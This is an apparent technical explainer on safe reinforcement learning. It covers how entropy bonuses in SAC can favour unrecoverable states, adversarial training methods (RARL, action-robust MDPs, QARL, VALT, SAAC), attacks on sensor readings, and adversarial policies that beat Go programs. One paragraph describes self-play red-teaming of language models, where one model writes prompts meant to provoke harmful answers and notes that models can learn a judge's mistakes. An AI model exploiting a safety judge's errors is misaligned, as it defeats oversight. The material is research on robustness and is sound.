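Near a cliff, fewer actions are safe, so the entropy bonus draws an agent away from danger. But in other tasks, the agent must act precisely to stay safe. A drone that has started to tip may recover only within a small range of motor speeds, but once it is falling beyond rescue, all motor speeds are equally good. The agent can then collect more entropy from the hopeless position than from the recoverable one. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that this can lead an agent to choose failure even after it has learned the task perfectly.

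### A precise state and a hopeless one

In a two-step toy problem, each action is a number between −1 and 1. At the first step, negative actions lead to a good state and all others lead to a bad state. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1, a tenth of the range, earn +1 and the rest earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The discount factor γ is 0.99 and the temperature α is 1.

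An agent that maximises return alone goes to the good state and then picks a number near zero. A maximum-entropy agent compares soft values, in which each range of actions counts as its width times the exponential of its value. With the final reward discounted once,

V(good) = ln(0.2 e^0.99 + 1.8 e^−19.8) ≈ 0.99 + ln 0.2 = −0.62,

V(bad) = ln(2 e^−0.99) = −0.99 + ln 2 = −0.30.

So the agent prefers the bad state. (Zhang and colleagues apply the discount at a different step and get −0.603 and −0.304.) It gives up a nearly certain +1 because a uniform distribution over the narrow range has an entropy of −1.61, compared with 0.69 for the full range. This difference of 2.30 in entropy outweighs the difference of 1.98 in discounted reward. The preference reverses when α falls below about 0.86, the point at which 2.30α equals 1.98. The risk of a wrong action has almost no effect on the preference,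 since in the good state this agent would pick one about once in 120 million visits.

The exact maximum-entropy policy would still choose the good state 42% of the time. SAC can't split its choices between the two states in this way, because its bell curve has only one peak. In the experiment, that peak settled in the middle of the bad half, so nearly every episode ended with −1, and taking the mode of the policy would not have helped. The bell curve must also be much narrower than the range of correct actions to keep its tails out of the −20 region, which reduces its entropy further. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the policies SAC learned widened the gap to −1.70 against −0.49.

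Increasing the penalty for mistakes does not solve this problem. If wrong actions in the good state carried a penalty of 2 instead of 20, the agent would prefer the good state, because it could spread its actions more widely there. It would also choose a wrong action on about a third of its visits. Once the penalty exceeds roughly 2.2, the agent prefers the bad state. Lowering the bad state's reward from −1 to −1.4, however, is enough to make the agent prefer the good state.

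### Why more training does not help

The toy problem is a case of a general construction, the entropic bifurcation extension. Take any task with continuous actions and choose a state. Between it and each state that can follow, insert a new state where the actions divide into two ranges. One range continues to the original next state and the other ends the episode. If the ranges have widths w₁ and w₂ and their actions have values Q₁ and Q₂, the soft value of the inserted state is

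α ln(w₁ e^(Q₁/α) + w₂ e^(Q₂/α)).

Narrowing the range of actions that continue lowers the soft value of a good route, and widening it raises the soft value of a poor one. The right choice of widths and dead-end reward can give the inserted state any soft value. The maximum-entropy policy at the chosen state can then be any distribution over actions, while the policy in the other original states stays the same. An additional reward for continuing offsets the extra step of discounting, so the policy with the highest ordinary return also stays the same. If every state is modified this way, the best maximum-entropy policy earns only as much as the worst policy in the original task.

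Each of these bad policies is the exact optimum of the maximum-entropy objective, so more data, wider exploration or a larger network would only bring the agent closer to it. In Han and Sung's four-room maze, by contrast, SAC stopped exploring because its value estimates were wrong. *Universal Stabilization for Maximum Entropy Optimization in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also lists settling on suboptimal policies among the difficulties of putting entropy in the reward.

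The loss in the theorem can be arbitrarily large because the task can be arbitrary. In a given task, the return that the agent gives up cannot exceed α times the extra entropy it gains. For a choice like the one in the toy problem, this limit is about 2.3 at α = 1 and 0.23 at α = 0.1, but it grows with the number of motors and steps. A drone that must keep each of four motors within a tenth of its range receives 9.2α less entropy bonus per step than one that can use any speeds. At α = 0.2, the difference is 1.84 per step, or 184 over a long episode with γ = 0.99. The return from flying well must exceed the return from crashing by at least that much.

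### A vehicle, a drone and a four-legged robot

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from data collected by its current policy and limits how far each update can change that policy. They gave PPO no entropy bonus and set SAC's temperature to 0.2. They trained each algorithm five times on each of six simulated tasks.

PPO did better in three of them: steering a vehicle along a curved track at high speed, flying a quadrotor along a path, and controlling the eight joints of a small four-legged robot. The paper shows the PPO results as learning curves, without printed scores. The contrast is clearest for the quadrotor. SAC quickly learned to fly when the agent controlled only the total thrust and the forward tilt. When the agent had to set the speed of each of the four rotors, SAC failed every time, while PPO could still learn.

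SAC and PPO differ in much more than the entropy bonus, so the researchers also looked for the cause within SAC. They trained a second set of critics on the same stored experience, but without entropy in the targets. When the vehicle was about to leave the track, the ordinary critics rated steering further off it more highly because the policy had high entropy in the states that would follow. The critics without entropy identified a small region of better actions, which braked and steered back, as PPO had learned to do. The stored experience was therefore sufficient to identify the better actions, but the entropy term distorted the ordinary critics' ratings. The quadrotor showed the same pattern at a moment when it needed more thrust to stay up. The researchers selected these individual states, so the examples illustrate the mechanism but do not show how often it operates.

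### Switching the bonus off where it misleads

A modified algorithm, SAC-AdaEnt, provides a more direct test. It compares the two sets of critics in every state. If their evaluations of a sample of actions differ too much, the actor learns from the critics trained without entropy in that state. The actor still receives a bonus for randomness in that state, but not for expected randomness in later states. Automatic temperature tuning can't adjust individual states this way because it applies one temperature to all of them.

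The table gives the average score and standard deviation. Higher scores are better, so for the first two tasks this means closer to zero.

| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic α | −1552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3285 ± 958 |

For the quadrotor, SAC-AdaEnt nearly halved the losses and made the results much more consistent, while automatic tuning made them worse. For the vehicle, both changes improved the average, but the runs varied so much that the evidence is weak. Soft Q-learning, another maximum-entropy method, also improved on both tasks with the same modification, though it still scored only −4499 on the quadrotor. Zhang and colleagues do not propose SAC-AdaEnt for general use, because reliably comparing the two sets of values is unrealistic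 with many action dimensions.

### Benchmarks that still favour SAC

SAC clearly beat PPO in the other three tasks. One was the one-legged Hopper, a common benchmark. Another was Acrobot, a two-part arm that has to swing itself upright and balance. In the third, an agent had to get past a wall to a goal behind it. It gained 500 points for reaching the goal and lost 200 for hitting the wall.

PPO got stuck in front of the wall. Moving towards the goal earned an immediate reward, so the policy settled on that movement and its random variation shrank until it stopped trying to go around. SAC's entropy bonus kept the variation large enough to find the ends of the wall. In Acrobot, PPO also stopped exploring too early and never learned to hold the arm upright. In Hopper, SAC learned to lean forward at a stage of training when its critics without the entropy term gave steadier poses higher values.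 The lean was risky, but it led to a better gait. A real robot exploring this way could fall more often before learning a good policy.

A task can require precision and still suit SAC. In *PPO vs. SAC*, Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu (2026) trained a simulated space robot to bring two four-jointed arms to separate targets, each at the correct angle and without colliding. Over five runs, SAC succeeded in 78.6% of attempts and PPO in 7.4%. SAC passed 80% success at some point in every run, after a median of 1.6 million steps, while PPO never did within 4 million. PPO tended to stay where it could collect rewards for partial progress instead of completing the task. SAC could also learn repeatedly from its rare early successes because it kept them in its replay buffer.

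The space robot needs accuracy at the end of its movement, but each action turns a joint by at most 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), so the agent can usually correct a poor action at the next step. This probably explains why the randomness did so little harm. By contrast, a quadrotor that has lost its balance may be unable to recover.

### When progress reduces the number of good actions

Maximising entropy can also cause failure in tasks with no dangerous states. In a shooting game from *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (Flavin and Sen, 2026), three targets take points from the agent every round until it hits them. In the version with discrete actions, the agent chooses a target and a place to aim, which gives 300 combinations. SAC performed worse here than in any of the paper's other environments. Each hit leaves the agent with fewer good actions and therefore less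 entropy to collect, so Flavin and Sen suggest that the entropy bonus in effect penalises progress.

Adjusting the temperature automatically made this worse. The usual entropy target in their experiments was half of the maximum. With 300 actions, that is as random as an even choice among 17. No good policy for three targets is that random, so SAC kept raising the temperature until the entropy bonus outweighed the reward. They report that the game needs an entropy target of 10% or 20% of the maximum, which is as random as an even choice among about two or three actions.

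### A safe return exchanged for a gamble

Maximising entropy can also make the worst outcomes much worse while barely changing the average. Ashlag and colleagues proved this for CVaR, the average return over a chosen worst fraction of cases. For any such fraction, any temperature above zero and any amount M, there is a task in which the best policy with an entropy bonus has a CVaR at least M lower than the best policy without one. The theorem covers both policy entropy and state entropy.

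The proof uses a choice between a certain return and a gamble with almost the same average. Suppose the certain return is 10, and the gamble returns −1,000 with probability 0.1 and about 122.2 otherwise, for an average of 9.99. An agent that maximises return always takes the 10. At α = 1, a maximum-entropy agent gambles 49.8% of the time, because the difference of 0.01 is much smaller than the entropy it gains by mixing the two. Its average return falls by only 0.005, but it gets −1,000 in about 5% of episodes, so its CVaR over the worst 5% drops from 10 to about −995. Making the bad outcome worse and the good one better would lower the CVaR further without changing the average.

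The agent's most likely action is still the safe one, so always taking it would prevent the harm in this example. This would fail if the gamble also led through a state with two equally good actions, because the extra 0.69 of entropy would make gambling the most likely choice.

The theorem doesn't mean that maximising return alone protects against rare disasters. If the gamble averaged 10.01, the agent without an entropy bonus would take it every time and average −1,000 over its worst 10% of episodes. The maximum-entropy agent would gamble about half the time and average −498 over its worst 10%. Neither objective accounts for the spread of outcomes, so a designer who cares about the worst cases has to limit them separately, as *SafeTAC* does.

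### Which tasks benefit

Policy entropy is the same whether the agent spreads its choices over equally good actions or equally useless ones. Maximising it helps with safety when the states with many usable actions are also far from failure. This was true of the pendulum that Massiani and colleagues tested, which had more room for error near upright. The opposite is true of the vehicle, which needs precise steering to stay on the track. Once it has gone too far off, the choice of action hardly matters.

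The size of the penalty for failure also matters. In Massiani and colleagues' cliff task, an agent that fell could also keep collecting entropy, but a large enough penalty outweighed this gain. The vehicle and quadrotor rewards in Zhang and colleagues' experiments depend on distance from the target, with further deductions for leaving the track or tilting, but include no separate penalty for losing control. A large penalty of this kind might have made the hopeless states unattractive, provided it applied to those states and not only to mistakes in the states that require precise actions.

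If the agent can undo its mistakes, as the space robot usually can, an entropy bonus that is too large mostly wastes time and reward. If it can't, the designer needs a temperature low enough that precise control is still worth more than the entropy it gives up. Return during training may not reveal the problem, since a low return could also mean that the agent has not explored enough. Training a second critic without the entropy term, as Zhang and colleagues did, can help to distinguish an excessive bonus from too little exploration. This requires no more experience from the robot, and if the two critics' estimates differ strongly in states where the robot is about to lose control, that suggests the bonus is causing the problem.

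## Training against an adversary that disturbs the agent

The adversary behind the entropy bonus exists only in the mathematics. A designer can also train the agent against an explicit adversary, a second policy that learns to disturb the agent while the agent learns its task. If the agent is a robot, the adversary may push it, take over some of its actions or falsify its sensor readings.

### A second learner that pushes the robot

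*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect is like a force on the feet against the direction of motion. An agent that withstands well-chosen forces should therefore cope with a different floor or a heavier body.

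In their method, RARL, the agent and the adversary observe the same state s and act at the same time, and both actions affect the next state. The agent receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r. With μ for the agent's policy, ν for the adversary's, and a and b for their actions, the problem is

max over μ, min over ν, of E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ].

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing its own policy alone. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) notes that at least one exists when there are finitely many states and actions. Computing it exactly takes time that grows exponentially with the number of actions, so RARL alternates between two steps:

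1. The adversary stays fixed while the agent plays episodes against it and improves with a standard algorithm.
2. The agent stays fixed while the adversary improves in the same way, with the sign of the reward reversed.

The adversary can have powers that the agent lacks. In the simulations, it pushed on the hopper's foot, or on the torso and both feet of HalfCheetah. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, the adversary learned to push the pole further over if the cart was still and the pole had begun to tilt. If the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, it pushed in the direction of travel, so that the cart had to go even faster to stay underneath. A push the other way would have let the cart recover by slowing down.

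Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with the adversary and 50 without. Even in tests without disturbances, the adversarially trained policies had a higher average reward on four of the five tasks, and the fifth was too easy to show a difference. The best policies from the two groups were much closer. On a two-legged walker, the best policy scored 5,854 with adversarial training and 5,418 without it, and on the hopper the scores were 3,590 and 3,614. Much of the average gain therefore came from fewer bad training runs. The adversarially trained policies also kept more of their reward when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the floor's friction.

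These experiments compared RARL only with training without disturbances, so they do not show that a learned adversary is better than random pushes. They also measured reward, which reflects safety only to the extent that the reward function does.

The designer sets the maximum force the adversary can use. If this limit is zero, RARL is ordinary training, and if it is too high, the agent can never do the task and learns nothing. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the adversary in a zero-sum game will almost always push as hard as it can. The paper therefore adds a cooperative term to the adversary's reward, so that the adversary starts with disturbances weak enough for the agent to recover from and uses stronger ones as the agent improves.

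### Taking over an action or mixing into it

To use RARL, a designer has to decide where the adversary can push and needs a simulator that allows it. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) proposed two versions of a method in which the adversary interferes with the agent's own actions instead, so the designer only has to choose one number, w, between 0 and 1.

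In the probabilistic action-robust MDP (PR-MDP), the adversary takes over the whole action with probability w. If π̄ is the adversary's policy, the robot's action u has the distribution

π_mix(u | s) = (1 − w) π(u | s) + w π̄(u | s).

In the noisy action-robust MDP (NR-MDP), the adversary mixes its action b into the agent's action a at every step:

u = (1 − w) a + w b.

Suppose a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1, w is 0.1, the agent chooses 0.5 and the adversary chooses −1. Under PR-MDP, the motor receives 0.5 on 90% of steps and −1 on the other 10%. Under NR-MDP, it receives 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35 on every step. The average command is 0.35 in both cases, but the risks differ. In a state where any negative command would tip the robot over, the NR-MDP agent is safe as long as it chooses more than about 0.11. The PR-MDP agent falls on 10% of its visits to that state whatever it chooses,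 so its only protection is to avoid states where one wrong action would make it fall. Tessler and colleagues compare PR-MDP to a sudden shove and NR-MDP to a steady force, such as extra weight.

PR-MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, whereas NR-MDP may require a random one. Suppose w = 0.5 and the reward is the distance of u from zero. Under NR-MDP, the adversary can cancel any fixed action a by choosing −a, making the reward zero. If the agent instead chooses −1 or 1 with equal probability, its expected reward is 0.5 whatever the adversary does. Under PR-MDP, the two actions never combine, so an agent that always chooses 1 has an expected reward of at least 0.5.

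For PR-MDP, Tessler and colleagues proved that a version of alternating training converges to the equilibrium when all calculations are exact. The proof does not apply to training with neural networks. They trained simulated robots with both PR-MDP and NR-MDP, using an algorithm with a deterministic policy, and then tested them at body masses that were not in training. Both methods usually beat ordinary training, even when the robots were unchanged. On the hopper, PR-MDP worked best with w between 0.1 and 0.15, while small changes in the settings could radically change the results of NR-MDP. Eysenbach and Levine later compared SAC with both methods.

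The adversary can do harm during training because the robot actually carries out its bad actions. So Tessler and colleagues also tried collecting experience without the adversary and using the adversary only in the updates. NR-MDP kept most of its benefit, but PR-MDP lost its advantage. A designer who has to train on real hardware therefore has a reason to prefer NR-MDP, even though it is sensitive to settings.

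Agents trained with PR-MDP did worse than ordinarily trained agents at balancing a pole on a cart. One explanation Tessler and colleagues offer is that an adversary with w = 0.1 was too strong for the agent to learn to balance at all. They had chosen this value using the hopper task and did not adjust it for other tasks.

### Why the two learners may not settle

Alternating training can cycle without settling on a policy. In the earlier game, a robot braces against a push from the left or right. If the robot always braces left, the adversary learns to push from the right. The robot then switches to the right, the adversary switches to the left, and the cycle repeats. Each player gives its best response every time, but the robot never learns the safe policy of bracing at random. When training stops, the robot has a policy that the next adversary would beat in every round.

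RARL can be unstable even on tasks much simpler than robot control. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) cite earlier work in which it failed to converge on linear systems with quadratic costs, which control engineers can solve exactly. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) tries to stabilise training by treating the players as a leader and a follower and restraining the adversary.

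An entropy bonus for each player can stop the cycling. In the bracing game, suppose both players have a temperature of 2 and the adversary starts by always pushing from the left. The robot's best response is to brace left 73% of the time. The adversary then pushes from the left 39% of the time, the robot moves to 44%, and the adversary moves to 53%. Both soon approach 50%. At a temperature of 0.5, the bonus is too small and the cycle continues, with the robot bracing left 98% of the time in one round and 2% in the next.

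Reddi and colleagues used the adversary's temperature to control how difficult it was. If Q(s, b) is the agent's expected return after the adversary's action b, the adversary's policy is

ν(b | s) ∝ exp(−Q(s, b)/α).

This is the formula for maximum-entropy RL with the sign of the value reversed. Suppose the adversary can choose between two pushes, and one would lower the agent's return by 5 points more than the other. The adversary chooses the more harmful push 62% of the time at α = 10 and 99% of the time at α = 1. When both players have an entropy bonus, economists call the solution a quantal response equilibrium, which models players who usually, but not always, choose their best action.

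The QARL algorithm starts with a high temperature, so the adversary acts almost at random and the agent can learn the basic task. It then lowers the temperature in stages. In each round, it draws several temperatures from a distribution and trains both players at each one. Afterwards, it shifts the distribution towards zero by a limited amount, provided the agent's estimated return stays above a threshold. By the end, the adversary has almost no entropy bonus and is as harmful as the one in RARL.

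Reddi and colleagues compared QARL with other methods on 15 simulated control tasks, with ten training runs each. The table shows percentage changes relative to SAC, which trained without an adversary. For the first column of results, they trained a new adversary against each finished policy. For the second, they changed properties such as mass and friction and used no adversary.

| Method | Against a new adversary | In changed conditions |
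|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| RARL with random noise in the updates | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Adversary's force rises on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Adversary's force rises as the agent improves | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

RARL did worse against a new adversary than SAC, which had trained without one, because strong disturbances during training had prevented RARL's agents from learning the tasks well. Making the adversary's choices gradually less random solved this problem, but gradually raising its force did not. QARL's advantage may be smaller in milder settings, because Reddi and colleagues deliberately chose strong disturbances, where a gentle start should help most.

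In a separate test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze while the adversary blew wind at it from the side. RARL converged to a poor policy. With QARL, the robot learned to anchor one leg to the ground and move with the others, and it still reached the goal in wind four times as strong as in training.

### False sensor readings

A robot may also fail because it misreads a situation it could otherwise have handled. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this problem as a state-adversarial MDP. The adversary replaces the true state s with a reading ŝ from a set B(s) of nearby states. The agent acts on the reading, but the outcome depends on the true state. For example, a car with a faulty position reading may steer into a wall that is closer than the reading indicates.

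For a fixed policy, the worst-case value satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) E[r + γV(s′)].

An ordinary MDP always has a policy that is best in every state, but there may be none when an adversary changes the agent's readings, because an agent that cannot tell two states apart may have to accept a worse result in one to do better in the other. Acting at random can also help. In one example with three states, the adversary changes the readings so that the normally optimal policy always takes the wrong action and earns nothing, while a policy that acts at random earns as much as it would without the adversary.

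False readings do little harm if the policy acts almost the same for every reading in B(s). Zhang and colleagues proved that the loss of value is at most a constant times the largest change in the action probabilities. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the constant to 2 max|r|/(1 − γ)² and replaced the largest change with the average over the states that the agent visits. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant is 20,000. Returns can differ by at most 200, so the bound is informative only if the action probabilities change by less than 1% on average. The bound is therefore more useful as a reason to make policies smooth than as a guarantee.

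The 2020 method adds a smoothness penalty to the training objective. For each state in the data, it searches B(s) for the reading that would change the action most and penalises the size of that change. The table compares this method with the more obvious approach of attacking the agent's readings during half of the training steps. The first number is the reward with accurate readings and the second is the reward under the strongest of five attacks.

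| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,168 / 734 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| PPO with attacks in half of the steps | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| PPO with the smoothness penalty | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

Policies trained under attack performed very poorly, even when the readings were accurate. The penalty made all three robots more robust without reducing their reward when they were not attacked, although Hopper still lost more than half of its reward under attack.

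### An adversary that plans ahead

A policy that responds smoothly to small changes in what the agent sees cannot protect the agent if its plan leaves no room for error. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a valley with two bridges, a short narrow one and a longer wide one. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but in fog the agent should take the wide one, however smooth its policy is. To learn this, the agent has to experience how false readings affect it many steps later.

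*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) showed how to train an adversary that plans this far ahead. If the agent's policy is fixed, choosing the worst readings is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the adversary's reward is −r. On a small grid, an adversary that could shift the agent's apparent position by one square made the agent walk into the same trap repeatedly. The agent's policy was a table, so the weakness was in the policy itself and not in a neural network. The learned adversary also made simulated robots run backwards, whereas earlier attacks had made them stop.

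The same researchers then trained the agent and this adversary in turns, a method they call ATLA. They also gave the agent a memory, because earlier readings and actions help it work out the true state. ATLA needs about twice as much experience as ordinary training, since each player learns while the other stays fixed. It also cannot easily use a replay buffer, because old experience comes from the adversary facing an earlier version of the agent.

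In 2024 and 2025, Nakanishi and colleagues adapted the idea to SAC, which learns from stored experience. The adversary's value is simply the agent's value with the sign reversed, so the agent's own critics can estimate it and the adversary needs no experience of its own. The earlier paper, *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024), also replaced the hard limit on false readings with a penalty for departing from a realistic noise distribution p(ŝ | s). The adversary then chooses readings with probability

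ν(ŝ | s) ∝ p(ŝ | s) exp(−V(s, ŝ)/α′),

where V(s, ŝ) is the agent's value if it acts on the reading ŝ, and α′ is a separate temperature for the adversary. Suppose three readings are equally likely under normal noise and would leave the agent with values of 10, 8 and 5. At α′ = 1, the adversary picks the worst reading 95% of the time, and the agent plans for a value of 6.0, including the adversary's penalty. At α′ = 10, it picks the worst reading 43% of the time, and the planned value is 7.5, close to the average of 7.7. The designer can therefore choose how pessimistic the agent should be.

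The 2025 paper tested two forms of this method, called VALT. VALT-SOFT uses the formula above, while VALT-EPS mixes the single worst reading with random ones. The table gives the training steps and rewards for HalfCheetah, and the worst reward for Walker2d. The worst reward is the lowest average reward under any of the attacks tested.

| Method | Steps (millions) | HalfCheetah, accurate readings | HalfCheetah, worst | Walker2d, worst |
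|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1 | 10,985 | −51 | 337 |
| SAC with a smoothness penalty | 1 | 6,350 | 2,026 | 5,180 |
| SAC in alternation with a learned adversary | 6 | 7,487 | 1,823 | 1,343 |
| ATLA, based on PPO | 10 | 5,082 | 3,504 | 2,359 |
| VALT-EPS | 1 | 6,027 | 4,647 | 3,442 |
| VALT-SOFT | 1 | 5,881 | 3,584 | 4,981 |

On HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS had the highest worst-case reward, using a tenth as much experience as ATLA. But its reward with accurate readings was 45% lower than plain SAC's, so it is a poor choice for a robot with reliable sensors. On Walker2d, the simple smoothness penalty was the most robust. On Ant, which has 111 state variables, VALT-SOFT became so pessimistic that training broke down when all the experience came from disturbed readings. Mixing in an equal share of experience from accurate readings generally worked well.

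### A limit on the loss under attack

All of the penalty methods need a weight that balances robustness against ordinary reward, and a designer usually finds it by trial and error. Andam and colleagues recast the choice as a constraint. The agent maximises its return J(π), subject to

J(π) − J_worst(π) ≤ η |J(π)|,

where J_worst(π) is the return under the strongest attack and η is the share of the return that the designer is willing to lose. This has the same structure as a cost budget, so a Lagrange multiplier λ can adjust the weight during training. The older methods correspond to keeping λ fixed.

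The effect of making λ adjustable depended on the robot. Compared with a fixed smoothness penalty, an adjustable λ raised the worst-case reward from 401 to 3,866 on Walker2d and from 3,796 to 4,802 on HalfCheetah, but lowered it slightly on Hopper, from 1,129 to 1,074. A stricter limit did not always help. Tightening η from 20% to 10% reduced another version's reward on HalfCheetah from 4,680 to 888 under one type of attack.

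The agents also did not reliably stay within the limit. On Hopper, with η at 20%, the version above lost 53% of its reward under the strongest attack. The algorithm cannot measure the true worst case during training, so it uses an estimate. Andam and colleagues left some terms out of this estimate to keep training stable, and they acknowledge that this can lead to violations.

They tested the methods unusually thoroughly, attacking each one on each robot with 2,328 learned adversaries. This took about 1,400 hours of processor time, whereas training a policy took two or three hours. Weaker tests can be very misleading. In 2020, a policy trained with the smoothness penalty earned a reward of 2,468 on Walker2d under the strongest of five attacks. With newly trained policies and stronger attacks, Nakanishi and colleagues measured 281 for the same kind of penalty, and Andam and colleagues measured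 401.

### Opponents that look for blind spots

A learned adversary can be more useful as a test than as a training partner. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained adversaries to play as ordinary opponents in games between two simulated humanoid robots. The adversaries could not apply outside forces to their victims or falsify their readings. The victims had learned by self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, and their policies stayed fixed while the adversaries learned. The adversaries won reliably with movements that looked random and uncoordinated, because observing those movements caused the victims to make mistakes.

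The board game Go was a harder test because the best programs play far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading program, at superhuman settings. It lured KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group. The adversary could still win when KataGo looked further ahead, examining ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

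KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from this attack to its training games. The new networks defended well against the original adversary, but not against adversaries that had trained on the new networks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports these results:

| KataGo network | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Ring-shaped group |
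| December 2023 | 512 | 91% | KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Ring-shaped group |

The attack on the December 2023 network was new and became less effective when KataGo searched more. The May 2024 result is more worrying, because the network had trained against ring-shaped groups for longer and was searching much further ahead. An agent's success against the adversary it trained with is therefore weak evidence of robustness. A fair test needs a new adversary trained against the finished policy, as in the experiments of Reddi and colleagues.

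Researchers have begun to use self-play to make language models safer. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a single model alternate between writing prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and answering them safely, while another model judged the results. The attacks became more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender, and the defender resisted standard attacks considerably better than one trained against a fixed attacker. In theory, a defender at the Nash equilibrium would answer every prompt safely. As with RARL, however, training is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium, and both sides would also learn the judge's mistakes.

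## Training away from an adversary that seeks unsafe behaviour

An adversary that tries to lower the agent's return will cause safety violations only if they reduce its reward. A designer can instead train the adversary to cause violations directly. The adversary in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) can concentrate its disturbances on breaking the constraints, and the agent has to stay safe despite them. In *ISAACS*, a fallback policy trains alongside an adversary that controls the disturbances.

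The agent can also use such an adversary as an example of what not to do. It earns its usual return plus a bonus for acting differently from the adversary. This bonus, called repulsion, began as a way to explore. In *Adversarially Guided Actor-Critic* (Flet-Berliac et al., 2021), the adversary learned to imitate the agent, and the agent tried to act in ways the adversary did not predict. This helped in tasks where rewards were extremely rare. *SAAC* (Flet-Berliac and Basu, 2022) replaced the imitator with an adversary that tries to break the safety constraint.

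### Two learners and one replay buffer

SAAC trains two soft actor-critics, one as the agent and one as the adversary. Only the agent acts in the environment, and its steps go into a shared replay buffer. At each update, the adversary learns from a batch of these steps, and then the agent does. The adversary therefore needs no experience of its own and never directly causes a failure. But because it learns only from the agent's experience, it can learn little about dangers the agent has not yet encountered.

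Flet-Berliac and Basu call this a non-zero-sum game because the adversary maximises risk while the agent maximises its return minus a multiple of that risk.

### From a Lagrangian to a distance between policies

The starting point is a CMDP with a limit on some measure of risk. Its Lagrangian subtracts β₀ times the risk from the return, where β₀ is the Lagrange multiplier. SAAC estimates the risk with the adversary's action value, Q_ν(s, a), which is the risk to expect after action a if the adversary chose every later action. With an entropy bonus at temperature α₀, the agent maximises, in each state,

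E_π[Q(s, a)] + α₀H(π) − β₀E_π[Q_ν(s, a)].

(The full objective also subtracts the adversary's entropy bonus, which the agent's policy cannot change.)

The adversary has the same temperature, so its best policy is ν(a | s) = exp(Q_ν(s, a)/α₀)/Z(s), where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

Q_ν(s, a) = α₀ ln ν(a | s) + α₀ ln Z(s).

The last term is the same for every action, so it does not affect the agent's choice. The risk penalty becomes −α₀β₀E_π[ln ν(a | s)]. By the definition of the KL divergence,

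−E_π[ln ν(a | s)] = KL(π ‖ ν) + H(π),

and the agent's objective is therefore

E_π[Q(s, a)] + αH(π) + βKL(π ‖ ν), with α = α₀(1 + β₀) and β = α₀β₀.

The last term is the repulsion. (The final formula in the paper omits a factor of α from another term, but the loss that trains the actor includes it.)

This step is possible because the adversary has an entropy bonus, which makes the logarithm of its action probabilities rank every action by risk. Without the bonus, the adversary would always take the riskiest action, and its policy would give no information about the others.

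Suppose a robot can sprint, walk or sit, with values of 5, 4 and 0, and the adversary estimates their risks at 2, 0 and 0. At α₀ = 1, the adversary sprints 79% of the time. An ordinary maximum-entropy agent would sprint 73% of the time and walk 27%. An agent trained away from the adversary sprints 27% of the time and walks 72% when β₀ = 1, and sprints 5% of the time when β₀ = 2.

In this example, β₀ = 1 doubles the agent's temperature from 1 to 2. The KL divergence contains −H(π), so it rewards the agent for concentrating on a few actions. The extra temperature cancels that reward, so the net weight on entropy stays at α − β = α₀ and the agent does not become correspondingly more random.

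The algorithm adjusts α and β separately, without enforcing this relation between them. It adjusts α to reach a target entropy, as SAC does, and β to reach a target distance between the two policies. If β rises above α, the net weight on entropy becomes negative and the derivation no longer holds.

A Lagrange multiplier on cost keeps rising as long as the agent exceeds its cost budget, but in SAAC, β falls once the agent's and adversary's policies are further apart than the target distance, even if the robot is still failing often. The designer therefore chooses how different the two policies should be without knowing how many failures that will allow.

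### Three measures of risk

The adversary's critic can measure risk in three ways:

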